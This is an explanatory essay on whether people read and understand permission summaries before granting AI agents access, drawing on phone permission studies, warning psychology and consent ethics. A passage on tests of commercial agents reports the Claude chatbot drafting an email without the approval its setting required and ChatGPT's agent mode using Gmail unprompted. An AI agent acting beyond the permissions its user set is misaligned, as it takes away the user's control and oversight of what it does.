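# Do people read and understand permission summaries before delegating to AI agents?

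## What is a permission summary, and when does approving one count as informed?

A permission summary describes what an app or an AI agent may do, then asks the user for a decision, usually to approve or refuse. Smartphone owners see one when they install an app or give one online service access to their account on another. Companies that sell AI agents now use permission summaries too, because an agent can send, buy and delete things on its user's behalf. Approving takes one click, but it is harder to establish whether that click reflects a decision. Most of the concepts for judging this come from two older fields, the psychology of warnings and the ethics of medical consent.

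Take an invented example. A freelance translator asks an AI agent to sort her expenses for the past quarter. Before the work starts, the app shows her five lines and two buttons, Approve and Cancel:

- read your mail
- read your bank records
- send messages for you
- spend up to $50
- for 30 days

The translator's five lines are a small authority manifest, a structured permission summary that appears before the work and lists actions, data, limits, duration and how to revoke the grant. *Delegation Rights*, a 2026 paper on property and AI agents, lists what a user should know for her authorisation to count as explicit: which agent she authorises, which data it can see, how long access lasts, which actions she permits and which need a separate confirmation. The five lines fall short of that standard because they omit the agent's identity and any separate confirmations. They also give her no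 way to revoke the grant early.

### Agents, tools and scopes

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, connected to tools that let it take actions as well as answer questions. A tool is software that the model can call with a short structured request, for example to search a mailbox or submit a payment. The scope of a permission grant is the set of actions and resources it covers.

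Other companies hold the translator's mail and bank records, so the agent needs access to her accounts there. It usually gets this through OAuth 2.0, a protocol that lets one service use a person's data at another without learning her password. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, give the example of an online calendar that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. The traveller logs in at the airline and approves a list of what the calendar may read. The airline then issues the calendar a token, a string of characters that grants this limited access. A central requirement of the protocol was that the token keep working while the traveller is offline. An agent with a token for a mailbox can therefore keep reading mail long after its user has closed the window.

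South and colleagues distinguish two kinds of limits that a grant can set. Task scoping specifies which actions or workflows the agent may carry out, which can be as broad as drafting a financial report or as narrow as creating one database entry. Resource scoping specifies which information, tools and services it may use or change. Ordinary software can enforce resource limits. If a folder is read-only, for example, the operating system rejects any attempt to write to it, regardless of the model's output. Task limits are harder to enforce because people state them in everyday language, and a phrase like "private emails" has no precise definition.

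For that reason, South and colleagues recommend resource limits as the foundation. A user would describe the limits in her own words, a language model would translate them into formal rules, and she would check and correct the result. The design is sensible engineering, but the result she checks is itself a permission summary, and catching a bad translation depends on her reading it closely.

In the translator's manifest, the first two lines name resources and the next two name kinds of action. None mentions expenses. The agent could read her medical correspondence or write to her clients without leaving its scope. Either action would be overreach, because the task calls for neither, yet she would have authorised it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners based on interviews and a survey, found that users judge an action by whether it matches what they wanted and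 whether they can undo it, as well as by whether the system allows it. The study recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for.

### Four moments of asking

A person first grants authority when installing or connecting something. Felt, Ha and colleagues studied Android phones in 2011 for *Android Permissions*. On those phones, the final installation page listed which of the system's 134 permissions an app requested, and the user could accept them all or cancel. Connecting an account to an agent is similar. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns users that connecting a service gives Claude permission to access and potentially modify data there, within the limits of what the user's own account can do.

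A standing rule sets whether an agent may take all later actions of a given kind without asking, must ask each time, or may never take them. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a setting that always allows a browser agent to act on a chosen site. Even then, the agent needs explicit approval before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation.

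Plan approval happens after the user states the task and before the agent starts it. In the older version of the Chrome side panel, Claude writes a plan listing the websites it will visit and the approach it will take. The user approves the plan or requests changes, and Claude then works within it. The newer panel skips this step. Claude starts work at once, and by default an automated check decides which actions go ahead, with few prompts to the user.

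A runtime prompt is a request to approve one action just before the agent takes it. The newer Chrome panel shows these prompts to users who switch to manual approval, with three choices: allow this time only, deny, or allow all for this website. By choosing the last option, the user sets a standing rule while in the middle of other work.

The timing of a permission request affects what a person can know about it. When the translator connects her bank, she cannot foresee what the agent will look up there in three weeks. A runtime prompt shows her the actual message and its recipient, but a long task may produce many prompts. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which users grant permissions without proper review. They suggest fixed rules for common cases and prompts for rare or sensitive ones, but concede that it is not easy to decide which cases those are.

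Agents make all four moments harder than apps did. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that one request can trigger a series of smaller actions across several services. If an agent gives a restaurant the user's address and the booking fails, the agent may try a second restaurant, which the user might have preferred from the start, but the first still has her address. She approved a dinner reservation, and no one asked her separately about sharing her address.

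### What users of agents can set

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the fullest account of the choices people have. It reviews 21 proposed systems in which each user, and not only the company behind the product, can influence what an agent may do. Six accept rules in plain language and five offer a fixed menu like phone permissions (one system does both). Another five give users nothing to set, because the system predicts the right policy from the request and its context. The remaining six use security labels, structured rules or program code. Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it.

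Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. They set up test accounts, granted a few permissions, gave each agent tasks under every available setting, and then tried to revoke the permissions.

| Agent | What the user could set | Where control ran out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Under "Needs approval", some actions went ahead without a prompt |
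| Claude Cowork (desktop agent) | Access to folders, such as reading or deleting files | No way to revoke access in the app; old sessions kept it when reopened |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approval or refusal of each action that needed permission | No way to approve in advance or turn the prompts off |
| ChatGPT, agent mode (remote browser) | Nothing | The agent used Gmail without a request |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) | Prompts by default, or automated review | Automated review applied to every tool in the session |

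In most of these products the user faced either frequent prompts or automated review, in which a model decides whether each action may run, often with little sign of how it decides. The Claude chatbot did not clearly separate the two. With "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that the system had marked the action as needing no approval. A draft does little harm, but a user who had read and understood the setting would still have predicted the wrong behaviour. Michael and Roesner reproduced the result at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. They could not inspect the code of any of the five products, so their walkthroughs show what a user would have seen but not what caused it.

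Several of these products have since changed. Anthropic merged the Claude chatbot with Cowork for its Pro and Max plans in September 2026 and extended the merger to large organisations in October (*Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise*, 2026). Its help page on connected accounts now points to a way to make Claude ask before each use of a chosen tool, an option that Michael and Roesner had looked for and not found. A larger change is that new sessions of its coding agent on most individual and team plans have run under automated review by default since August 14, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An October 22 update announced the same default for most Claude apps from the following week. The same article mentions a new version of Codex's automated review, released that summer. Many users who once saw frequent prompts will now see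 few unless they change a setting, so what they approved at the start matters more.

### From noticing to acting

Research on product labels and workplace hazards can be used to break an approval into steps. The communication–human information processing (C-HIP) model, which Michael Wogalter and colleagues developed in the 1990s, traces a warning from its source, through a channel such as a label or screen, to a receiver. The receiver must then notice the warning, understand it, believe it, be motivated to heed it, and act. In *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation*, Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002) write that an effective warning must first get people's attention, since they are often busy with something else.

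The translator could drop out at any stage. She wants her expenses sorted, so she may notice only the Approve button. Mayhorn and Wogalter's *Preface to the Special Issue* divides attention into switching to a warning and staying with it, and a glance at five lines is only the switch. If she reads them, she may take "send messages" to mean messages to her accountant. She may understand the line but assume that a reputable company would never let its agent write to her clients. Or she may believe that it could, but approve anyway because she has a tax deadline at midnight.

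Even a careful reader can misunderstand a description of permissions. Anthropic's Chrome guide describes a mode in which Claude does not pause to ask and nothing checks its actions, but further down it lists actions that require explicit permission in every mode.

Each link depends on the one before it, so a failure at any link breaks the chain. A user cannot understand a line she has not seen, and even a strong wish to protect her clients gives her no reason to refuse a permission she has misread. If 80 percent of the people who reach each of the five links get past it, only about 33 percent (0.8 to the fifth power) complete the chain. If only 20 percent notice the text, better wording cannot raise the share who make an informed decision above 20 percent. Felt and colleagues, who turned the five links into questions about Android's permission screens, left belief and motivation out of their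 studies because most users had already failed at attention or comprehension.

C-HIP needs some adjustment before it fits permissions. A warning label on a solvent has one right response, such as putting on gloves, whereas a person may read every line of a permission summary, understand it and sensibly approve. We therefore can't tell from a high approval rate whether people read the summary carefully or not at all. The important question is whether their answer depends on the content, for example whether the translator would have refused if the fourth line had read "spend up to $5,000". C-HIP also assumes, as Felt and colleagues note, that a person acts on the warning at once. That suits a runtime prompt better than a 30-day grant, whose terms the translator would have to remember in the fourth week.

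### When approval counts as consent

Someone can pass every link of the chain without meaningfully consenting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, valid consent in medical ethics must be informed and voluntary, and the person must have the capacity to decide. A person also consents to someone else's action *under a certain description*. The translator who approves "send messages for you" while picturing a note to her accountant has agreed to the action as she pictured it, but the agent may act under a much wider description.

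Philosophers disagree about how much understanding informed consent requires. Many hold that disclosure is meant to produce understanding, so a consent form has failed if patients sign it without understanding it. Others reply that a person who had a fair chance to understand, and neglected it, has still given valid consent. On this second view, a company that provides a clear manifest has done its part even if nobody reads it, and the manifest may be enough to make the agent's actions legitimate. But the first view fits oversight better, because the translator was also supposed to keep the agent within bounds, and she cannot do that without understanding what she approved.

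Voluntary consent requires a real option to refuse, a condition that C-HIP lacks. The European Commission's guidance on consent to the use of personal data requires that people can refuse or withdraw consent without being disadvantaged. In one example, a film service asks customers for their sexual orientation or political beliefs while collecting the data it needs for the contract. Customers may think they have to agree in order to see the films. The Commission calls this "tied consent" and does not consider it freely given.

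The example helps to sort the translator's five lines. An agent cannot sort expenses without some record of them, so losing the service when she refuses access to her bank records is a consequence of the task. Sorting expenses does not require sending messages or spending money. If her only alternative to granting those permissions is Cancel, the app has made a service she wants conditional on permissions she may not want. The Android install page worked in this all-or-nothing way. An employee whose firm requires the agent has even less choice, and the Commission lists employment as a relationship in which an imbalance of power can keep consent from being freely given.

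Consent can be valid even when the alternatives are poor. The Stanford entry gives the example of a rich patient whose only hope is a very unpleasant drug. It would be absurd to call her treatment illegitimate for lack of voluntary consent. One answer is that an offer undermines consent only when the offer itself unfairly removes options. By that measure, it is acceptable to ask for broad access when a task needs it, but not to bundle in unneeded permissions. Users must also be able to refuse access after they first approve it. Michael and Roesner found that Claude Cowork gave users an initial choice about a folder but no way to reverse it inside the app.

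Even a well-informed and freely given approval provides only one person's consent. The translator's mailbox holds messages from clients, relatives and perhaps a doctor, and she cannot consent for them. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* raises the question of whose consent should govern when an agent's actions affect people who never dealt with it.

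## Have people read and understood the permission screens of phones and connected accounts?

In the autumn of 2011, Felt and colleagues tested three stages of the C-HIP model (attention, comprehension and behaviour) on Android's installation screen. They ran two studies so that they could check the results of one against the other.

The first was an internet survey, which the researchers advertised inside Android apps in the United States and Canada with a free music download as a reward. They kept 308 valid responses. Respondents reported what they had looked at before their last download, then saw three permission warnings drawn at random from a set of eleven. For each warning, they chose what it would let an app do. The options were four possible meanings, "none of these" and "I don't know".

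In the second study, 25 people from the San Francisco area brought their own phones to a coffee shop. To hide their interest in security, the researchers introduced themselves as computer science students and advertised under the name of a colleague with no online presence. Each participant installed a parking app and then a coupon app, thinking aloud during the second task. After each participant passed the screen listing the coupon app's permissions, the interviewer asked what had been on it. Later, participants opened the settings of an app they already used and explained its permissions line by line.

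### Who looked at the installation screen

In the survey, 17.5 percent of respondents said they had looked at permissions before their last download, while 71 percent said they had looked at reviews. In the coffee-shop observation, four of 24 participants (17 percent) looked at the permissions, after the researchers excluded one person who had never installed an app without help. Ten did not look but knew that the screen listed permissions, and the other ten did not know the list existed. The similar results are reassuring because the survey relied on memory and the observation did not, but with only 24 people observed, the true share who look could be between 5 and 37 percent.

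Three of the ten who knew about the list but skipped it said they used to read it and had stopped, which may be an early sign of habituation. Two of the ten who did not know about it had never read the screen because they thought it contained legal terms. Even among the survey respondents with the strongest privacy attitudes, only 40.5 percent said they had looked, compared with 13.9 percent of everyone else.

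People reported paying more attention in interviews from the same year. For *A Conundrum of Permissions*, Kelley, Consolvo and colleagues (2012) interviewed 20 Android users in Pittsburgh and Seattle. Half of them brought up the permission screen before the interviewer did, and many said they read or skimmed it regularly. The paper's abstract describes the screens as generally read, but its conclusion describes them as largely ignored. The coffee-shop observation is better evidence on attention, because the interviewers did not watch anyone install an app. The store's design also made it easy to miss the screen altogether, since a double tap on the price button approved the permissions without stopping at the screen.

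### What the words meant to people

The survey's comprehension scores were very low. Of the 302 people who answered all three questions, eight (2.6 percent) got them all right. Only 21 percent of individual answers were fully correct, which required ticking every right meaning and no wrong one. Another 17 percent were right but incomplete, and 15 percent mixed right and wrong meanings. In total, 53 percent of answers included at least one correct choice and so showed some idea of what the permission was for.

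The layout of Android's permission screen misled people about CALL_PHONE, a permission that let an app place phone calls. The screen showed a large heading, "Services that cost you money", above the smaller label "Directly call phone numbers". Thirty respondents chose the correct answer, "place phone calls", and 27 chose "charge purchases to your credit card". Only 16 of 83 gave a fully correct response. The heading was accurate, since calls can cost money, but someone who read only the heading could reasonably have thought it referred to purchases.

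The same thing happened in the coffee shop, where participants described permissions too broadly 29 percent of the time. Felt and colleagues could trace all but three of these descriptions to a category heading. The permission to read contacts, for example, came under "Personal information". One participant thought it covered their passwords, and another thought it covered all the data on her phone. Overestimating permissions can be a problem too, because someone who believes that every app gets dangerous powers has little reason to compare one app's list with another's.

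Participants did not do much better with an app they knew, though the researchers had expected its purpose to help explain its requests. On average, participants described 39 percent of the permissions correctly, and a quarter of the time they read a line aloud but could not explain it at all.

Participants did no better on a more practical question. They had just gone through the app's whole list of permissions when the interviewer asked whether the app could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. Of the four whose apps could send messages, three said they could not. Of the 21 whose apps could not, eleven said they could. One of these eleven, who had some experience developing Android apps, did not know whether texting needed its own permission, so he reasoned that two of the listed permissions probably included it.

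His mistake points to a general problem with lists of permissions. Readers can work out what an app cannot do only if they know what else the list could have included, and no user could realistically remember Android's full set. The translator in the earlier example has the same problem. Her five lines do not mention sharing her records with another company, so she cannot tell whether the agent is unable to do that or whether "send messages for you" covers it.

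Kelley and colleagues asked interviewees to explain ten permissions as they would to a less technical friend. No one understood all ten, and most people repeated the words on the screen. One woman thought the line about modifying and deleting the contents of her memory card was a notice that the card was nearly full. Another guessed that "coarse (network-based) location" referred to some sort of satellite. Few realised that "read phone state and identity" exposed a unique identifier for the phone, which many advertising packages required.

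All 20 interviewees also believed or hoped that someone checked apps before they went on sale. They imagined screening for viruses and copyright violations, and even usability tests. Google did no such advance review at the time. Someone who believed that experts had already vetted an app had a sensible reason to skip the permission screen, and clearer wording on the screen would not have removed that reason.

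However, five of the 25 coffee-shop participants (20 percent) knew about the permission screen and described at least 70 percent of their app's permissions correctly. Two of the five had also cancelled an installation because of permissions.

However, people's claims about past refusals may be unreliable. In the survey, 57 percent said they had at some point decided against an app because of its permissions. But they answered just after the quiz had drawn their attention to permissions, and the "yes" options came first in the list. In the coffee shop, where the interviewer asked for details, only five of 25 people could give them. Two of those five had scored very poorly on comprehension, and one had not described a single permission correctly, so refusing an app doesn't show that someone understood its permissions.

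### Prompts at the moment of use

Apps built for Android 6.0, released in 2015, no longer presented the whole list of permissions at installation. They requested access to things such as the microphone or contacts while the person was using the app, and the user could refuse one request and still grant the others. Apple's iOS had worked this way since 2012. The Android change addressed the installation screen's all-or-nothing choice and lack of context. The new prompt was also much harder to miss, because it covered the app until the user responded.

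Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues studied the new prompts in *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (2017). For six weeks, 157 people in the United States ran an app on their own phones that recorded each permission decision and, up to a daily limit, showed them a survey about it right afterwards. They granted 84 percent of requests, though about half of them refused at least one.

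| Reasons for granting | Share of grants | Reasons for refusing | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted a feature that needed the permission | 68% | The app shouldn't need it | 41% |
| Trusted the developer | 32% | The app should still work without it | 40% |
| Thought the app wouldn't work otherwise | 24% | Could always grant it later | 40% |
| Wanted the screen to go away | 10% | Wanted the screen to go away | 13% |

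Participants could choose several reasons for each decision. Few said they had only wanted to clear the screen, which counts against the idea that people approve purely by reflex. For most grants, they gave a reason connected to what they were trying to do. However, they picked these reasons from a list after the fact, and a tired user may well choose a reason that sounds respectable over the true one. People can also have a good reason to grant a permission without understanding how much it allows. Someone who wants to send a photo has a reason to allow access to storage, whether or not they know that the app can then see all their other photos.

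Bonné and colleagues found some evidence of this gap. When asked right after granting a permission, people said they minded doing so 10 percent of the time. At the end of the study, the researchers asked how comfortable participants would be if a particular app could see particular data, such as the pictures on their phone. They did not tell participants that the app already had permission to do so. In 29 percent of cases, people were "not at all comfortable". The later question also covered permissions granted before the study, so the two figures do not measure a change of mind. But it described the data in concrete terms, and some people may have understood only then what they had allowed.

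A much larger study found similar behaviour in other countries. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, followed 1,719 people in ten countries and regions for 30 days and recorded about 36,000 decisions. Participants refused 16.7 percent of requests, and their main reasons were similar to those in the smaller study.

Participants in the larger study also reported whether they had expected each request. They refused 26.9 percent of the requests they had not expected and 12.2 percent of those they had. This is some of the best field evidence that people's answers depend on the content of a prompt, though they still approved nearly three-quarters of the unexpected requests.

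People were poor at predicting an app's permission requests before they had used it. Just after installation, participants marked which permissions they thought the app would need. Depending on the type of permission, they correctly foresaw a request in only 7 to 20 percent of the cases the researchers classified. Far more often, they expected a request that never came. This is a problem for any summary shown before the work starts, because people then have little to compare it with. Expectations improved with use. In a quarter of the cases where the researchers had answers from both installation and the time of the request, people had not foreseen the request at installation but were not surprised when it appeared.

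The study also found that people refused 7.1 percent of permission requests when the app explained why it needed the permission before the system's own prompt appeared, and 15.4 percent when it didn't. This difference may only show that people who would have refused never reached the system prompt. Many explanations come with a "Not now" button, and when a user presses it the app may never trigger the prompt. Cao and colleagues did not count these cases as refusals. They found 540 of them in English alone, against 1,804 explanations in all languages that were followed by a recorded decision. Counting the 540 as refusals puts the refusal rate for explained requests at about 28 percent, well above the rate for unexplained ones. This figure is rough, partly because some of the 540 came from web pages in a browser.

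People also sometimes wanted narrower permissions than the system offered. Participants said they would have preferred to make 24 percent of their grants temporary. Android 10 let users limit location access to when the app was open, and they chose this limit in two-thirds of their location grants. Someone who approves a request on a screen with only two buttons may therefore have preferred a more limited permission.

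About 29 percent of the participants who described themselves as sensitive about privacy still refused few requests. Their expectations of what apps would request tended to be more accurate than other people's, so some of them probably approved because they knew what to expect rather than out of carelessness.

### How much of a runtime prompt people understand

In *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) tested comprehension directly with 359 Android and iPhone users. Each respondent saw four permission prompts and was asked to select everything the app could do after each approval. Only 6.1 percent got all four completely right.

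Most users knew the main thing each permission allowed, but far fewer knew the rest. Among Android users who saw the prompt for contacts, 90 percent knew that the app could read their contacts. A third knew that it could also save new ones, and about a quarter knew that it could read the email address of their Google account. Only 8.3 percent identified everything the permission allowed. For the prompt about making and managing phone calls, 79 percent knew that the app could make calls, but fewer than a quarter knew that it could read the phone's unique identifier.

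In both cases the missing facts were not on the screen. Android grouped several permissions under one short description, so even a careful reader could not have learned from it that "access your contacts" included an email address. Respondents did much better where the description matched the permission, as with location, where 80.5 percent of Android users gave a fully correct answer. Shen and colleagues conclude that the prompts give people too little information, and their results fit that explanation better than inattention.

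The wording could also make a permission seem broader than it was. About 40 percent of Android respondents thought that permission to take pictures and record video also let an app look at existing pictures. On iPhones, the prompt includes the developer's explanation of the request. More than half of iPhone respondents did not know that the developer had written it, and most of those people thought it came from the system. Like the people Kelley and colleagues had studied a decade earlier, who trusted that apps were screened, they credited apps with a check that no one had made.

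Understanding a permission seems to matter somewhat when people decide whether to grant it. In a second survey, 1,200 people decided whether to give three invented apps access to their contacts, calendar or location, and then answered questions about what the permission covered. In three of the six comparisons (three apps on each of two systems), people who understood the permission were significantly less likely to grant it, by about 8 to 10 percentage points. The other three showed no significant difference. Respondents were not randomly assigned to understand the permission, so caution about privacy may explain both their understanding and their refusals.

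The respondents then decided again after seeing an extra message about the app. Some messages were unfavourable, such as one saying the app would read the data while not in use, and others were favourable. Every unfavourable message led a significant number of people to switch from allowing to refusing, while fewer than half of the favourable ones produced a significant change the other way. The apps were imaginary, and no one had anything to lose by refusing, but people could clearly use information about a request when they were shown it.

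The move to runtime prompts also created a new misunderstanding. Newer Android phones still accepted apps built for the old system and granted them all their permissions at installation. Of 4,636 users whose phones Shen and colleagues examined in 2018, 62 percent had at least one such app. The store displayed a notice before installation, but 38 percent of the Android users in the first survey wrongly thought the app would request permission again later, because that was how permissions normally worked. Users of AI agents face a similar risk when a product switches from frequent prompts to automated review.

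Few people later found such surprises on their own. Shen and colleagues interviewed 20 people, of whom two regularly reviewed their permission settings and eight said they never would. When the interviewers had them look, five quickly noticed permissions they had not expected an app to have.

### Prompts that people can ignore

Phone users have to answer or dismiss a permission prompt before they can continue. In Chrome on desktop, the prompt is a small box that hangs from the address bar while the page stays usable, so people can allow the request, deny it, close the box or ignore it. Harbach (2024), in *Websites Need Your Permission Too*, reports how people responded over 28 days in June 2023, using data from more than 100 million Chrome installations.

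| Response in desktop Chrome | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Ignored | 42.7% |
| Closed without an answer | 33.9% |
| Allowed | 14.6% |
| Denied | 8.8% |

On Android, people granted about 84 percent of requests. Most website requests were to send notifications or learn the user's location, and 84 percent of the prompts for the four most common permissions appeared without any click or key press on the page in the previous five seconds, so users had often done nothing to suggest that they wanted the feature. When a site requested the camera, perhaps for a video call, they allowed it about two-thirds of the time. The approval rate thus depends heavily on what is requested, when the prompt appears and whether people can leave it unanswered, so the higher rate on Android doesn't show that people are more careful at a desk.

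Harbach also collected about 16,500 usable responses to a short questionnaire on why people acted as they did. Among those who ignored a prompt, 30 percent said they had not noticed it. About half gave a reason that Harbach classed as rational, such as not needing the feature, not trusting the site or wanting to decide later. Among those who allowed a request, 73 percent gave such a reason and 6 percent said they wanted the prompt to go away.

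Only about 1 percent of those invited answered the questionnaire, and people who dislike interruptions were presumably the least likely to answer. The behavioural data do not have this problem, although they exclude users who had turned off data sharing. They show that users mostly leave a prompt unanswered if it is easy to ignore. This is fairly safe for website permissions, because an ignored request leaves the website without access. An agent that waits for approval would be safe too, but its user might come back hours later to find that it had done nothing.

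### Connecting one account to another service

The closest precedent for giving an agent access to a mailbox is the screen on which people connect an online account to another company's app. An early version was Facebook's dialog, which appeared when an outside app requested a user's data. Felt and colleagues describe a study in which King and colleagues ran a survey through such an app, and only a minority of respondents said they had noticed the dialog. However, the respondents knew that a privacy researcher had made the app and may have been less attentive for that reason.

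A recent study of Google's connection screens reports much more favourable results. *OAuthHub* (Li, Tian and Jin, 2026) presents a system that filters a person's data on their own device, so that an outside app receives only what it needs. Li, Tian and Jin examined 62 apps that connect to Google accounts, compared what each requested with what its described functions required, and judged that 50 requested too much. For instance, a travel feature in Uber needs flight details but requests access to every email.

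The researchers surveyed about 100 people in the United States online. Each participant considered three apps: Zoom with access to a calendar, Uber with access to Gmail, and the note-taking app Notability with access to Google Drive. For each app, participants saw either the usual connection screen or the new system's narrower request, chosen at random. With the usual screen, 97 percent understood that Zoom would get access to all their calendar events. The figures for Uber and Notability were 94 and 91 percent.

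It is hard to square this with the 2.6 percent of Android users who answered three questions correctly in 2011. The wording of the test explains a good deal. Immediately after showing the Zoom screen, Li and colleagues asked what data Zoom would be able to access and offered four answers:

- events that the user explicitly shares with others
- all of the user's calendar events
- all Zoom meeting events
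- the topics, times and links of Zoom meetings

The correct option is by far the broadest. Someone who had noticed only that Zoom requested access to "the calendar" would probably choose it. The question did not test whether people knew that Zoom could also edit and delete events or access their contacts. Felt and colleagues, by contrast, accepted an answer only if it included every correct meaning and no incorrect one. Li and colleagues measured whether people understood the gist while the screen was still fresh in their minds.

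This suggests that the results conflict for two separate reasons: people do better when someone directs them to the screen, and when they are asked for the gist rather than exact limits. Without prompting, people often miss the screen altogether, as the coffee-shop participants did. But that doesn't explain the low comprehension scores in Felt's and Shen's surveys, which put the permission text directly in front of respondents before questioning them.

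The next table therefore omits attention and compares how often people knew one main thing a permission allowed with how often they identified everything on the researchers' list.

| Study | Permission | Knew a main use | Knew the full extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt and colleagues | Full internet access | 41% | 11% |
| Felt and colleagues | Read contact data | 61% | 13% |
| Shen and colleagues | Contacts (Android) | 90% | 8% |
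| Shen and colleagues | Phone (Android) | 79% | 10% |
| Shen and colleagues | Location (Android) | 90% | 80% |
| Li and colleagues | Calendar, for Zoom | 97% | Not tested |

The results largely support the distinction between gist and limits. The same people, looking at the same prompt, could know that an app would read their contacts and still miss most of what else it could do. But the table also shows that people can miss the gist. Only 41 percent of respondents in 2011 knew that "full Internet access" let an app send information to its maker's server. The location result shows that exact limits are not always hard to understand. Much depends on whether the screen describes the permission fully and in familiar terms. The studies are only loosely comparable because they used different samples, screens and numbers of correct answers, and people may have learned more about apps since 2011.

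For all three apps, more than 40 percent of survey participants who saw the usual screen said they were unlikely to grant the request. These were stated intentions, and the study did not compare them with participants' earlier behavior. On real phones, people refused only about 16 percent of requests. Refusing in a survey has no consequences, but someone who actually refuses Zoom access to a calendar may have to enter meetings by hand. The order of the questions probably also mattered, because participants had to think about how much data the app would get just before they said whether they would allow it.

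With the narrower request, the share of participants unlikely to grant Zoom access fell from 42.5 to 12 percent, and the results for the other two apps were similar. So people who had looked at the screen did respond to the breadth of access. It is less clear how much of the fall was due to breadth alone, because participants were also told that the new system would process their data on their own device and send on only the results, which is reassuring in itself.

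Most people who looked at the screen for connecting an agent to their mailbox would probably understand that the agent could read their mail. They would also need to know whether it could delete messages and how long its access would last, but the survey covered neither. According to Li and colleagues, most account providers end an app's access only after it has gone unused for six months, and a few never end it. An agent that checks the mailbox every morning would keep its access indefinitely.

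## What does repetition do to attention, and can design restore it?

Three people in the 2011 coffee-shop study used to read Android's permission screen but had stopped. People might stop for at least three reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

Habituation is a decline in response to a stimulus that a person meets repeatedly without consequence. According to *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019), researchers have long agreed on nine or ten regularities in how habituation behaves, but not on what explains them. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) relies on a theory in which the brain stores a model of what it has seen and compares each new sight with it. When the two match, the response weakens without the person deciding anything. When the stimulus changes, it no longer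 fits the model, so the response recovers. A break from the stimulus has a similar effect because the model fades.

Consent fatigue means approving requests without considering them because there are too many. It can happen even when the requests all look different, because the person has lost patience with deciding. Cookie notices are the usual example. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) report in *(Un)informed Consent* that more than 60 percent of popular European websites have displayed them since the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, and that users quickly tired of them.

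Someone may also ignore warnings on purpose, because they are nearly always harmless.

### When it makes sense not to read

The best-known argument for deliberately ignoring security advice comes from *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities*, a 2009 paper by Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research. Herley argues that everyone who follows a piece of advice spends time and effort on it, but only the few who would otherwise have been harmed benefit. If the total effort outweighs the harm it prevents, ignoring the advice is sensible.

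Suppose that one permission prompt in 1,000 contains a bad request and each prompt takes 10 seconds to read. Someone who reads them all spends 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, for each bad request they catch. At $30 an hour, that time costs about $83. If the bad request would have cost less than that, approving all 1,000 prompts unread is cheaper. If the reader recognises only half of the bad requests, each catch costs twice as much. But when a bad request could cost $5,000, reading the prompts is well worth the time.

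Users rarely know how common or how harmful bad requests are. If one request in 1,000 is bad, a person has an 82 percent chance of seeing none in 200 prompts, so their experience usually won't show them that any prompt matters. They may also fail to consider harm to other people. If an agent sends the translator's bank records to her clients, much of the harm falls on her, but if it sends one client's documents to another, much of it falls on the clients.

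These explanations lead to different predictions. Changing how prompts look should regain the attention of habituated users, but it leaves tired users with just as many decisions and gives those who ignore prompts on purpose no new reason to read them. Higher stakes should matter most to this last group. Removing prompts for harmless actions should help all three.

### Repetition over days and weeks

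In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow, to observe habituation directly. Activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply by the second time people saw a warning. It fell less for "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance each time they are shown. A follow-up, *From Warning to Wallpaper* (2016), found similar results after scanning 25 people and then tracking the mouse movements of 80 others on their own computers.

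Neither study showed how habituation develops over longer periods, so Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people for half an hour a day for five consecutive days while recording their eye movements. Each day, participants saw 20 warnings that always looked the same and 20 that changed, each shown four times among pictures of ordinary software. The changes were a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggle and a zoom.

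Participants' eyes came to rest on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight. Attention fell more slowly for the changing warnings. However, participants saw 260 images a day while lying in a scanner, and their only decision was how severe to rate each warning.

The same researchers' field experiment was closer to what someone approving permissions faces. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three apps each weekday from an app store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. Students were instructed to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or recording audio at any time, and had to pass a quiz on the four before starting. They saw fewer than five permission lists a day on average.

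At the start, students rejected 87 percent of the apps with forbidden permissions. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55 percent, while those who saw a changing design with 16 variations rejected 76 percent. The odds of rejecting a risky app were also roughly twice as high when the warning came after a break of a day or more.

The students knew exactly which permissions to refuse, so the fall from 87 to 55 percent reflects a failure of attention or motivation, not poor comprehension. But no app did any harm, so students may have learned that the forbidden permissions didn't matter. Vance and colleagues call this the "crying wolf" effect and point out that the students who saw changing warnings had the same harmless experience. This is a good reason to attribute the 21-point gap between the groups to habituation, but it doesn't explain why even the group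 with changing warnings fell by 11 points. The experiment also lasted only three weeks, so it doesn't show whether the advantage of changing warnings would last for a year.

### Habits carried over from other screens

People can respond out of habit to a screen they have never seen. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed each of 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of twelve versions of a consent dialog. Polite requests and button labels that presented the decision as voluntary made people less likely to consent. This was surprising because social psychology research had found that politeness makes people more willing to agree.

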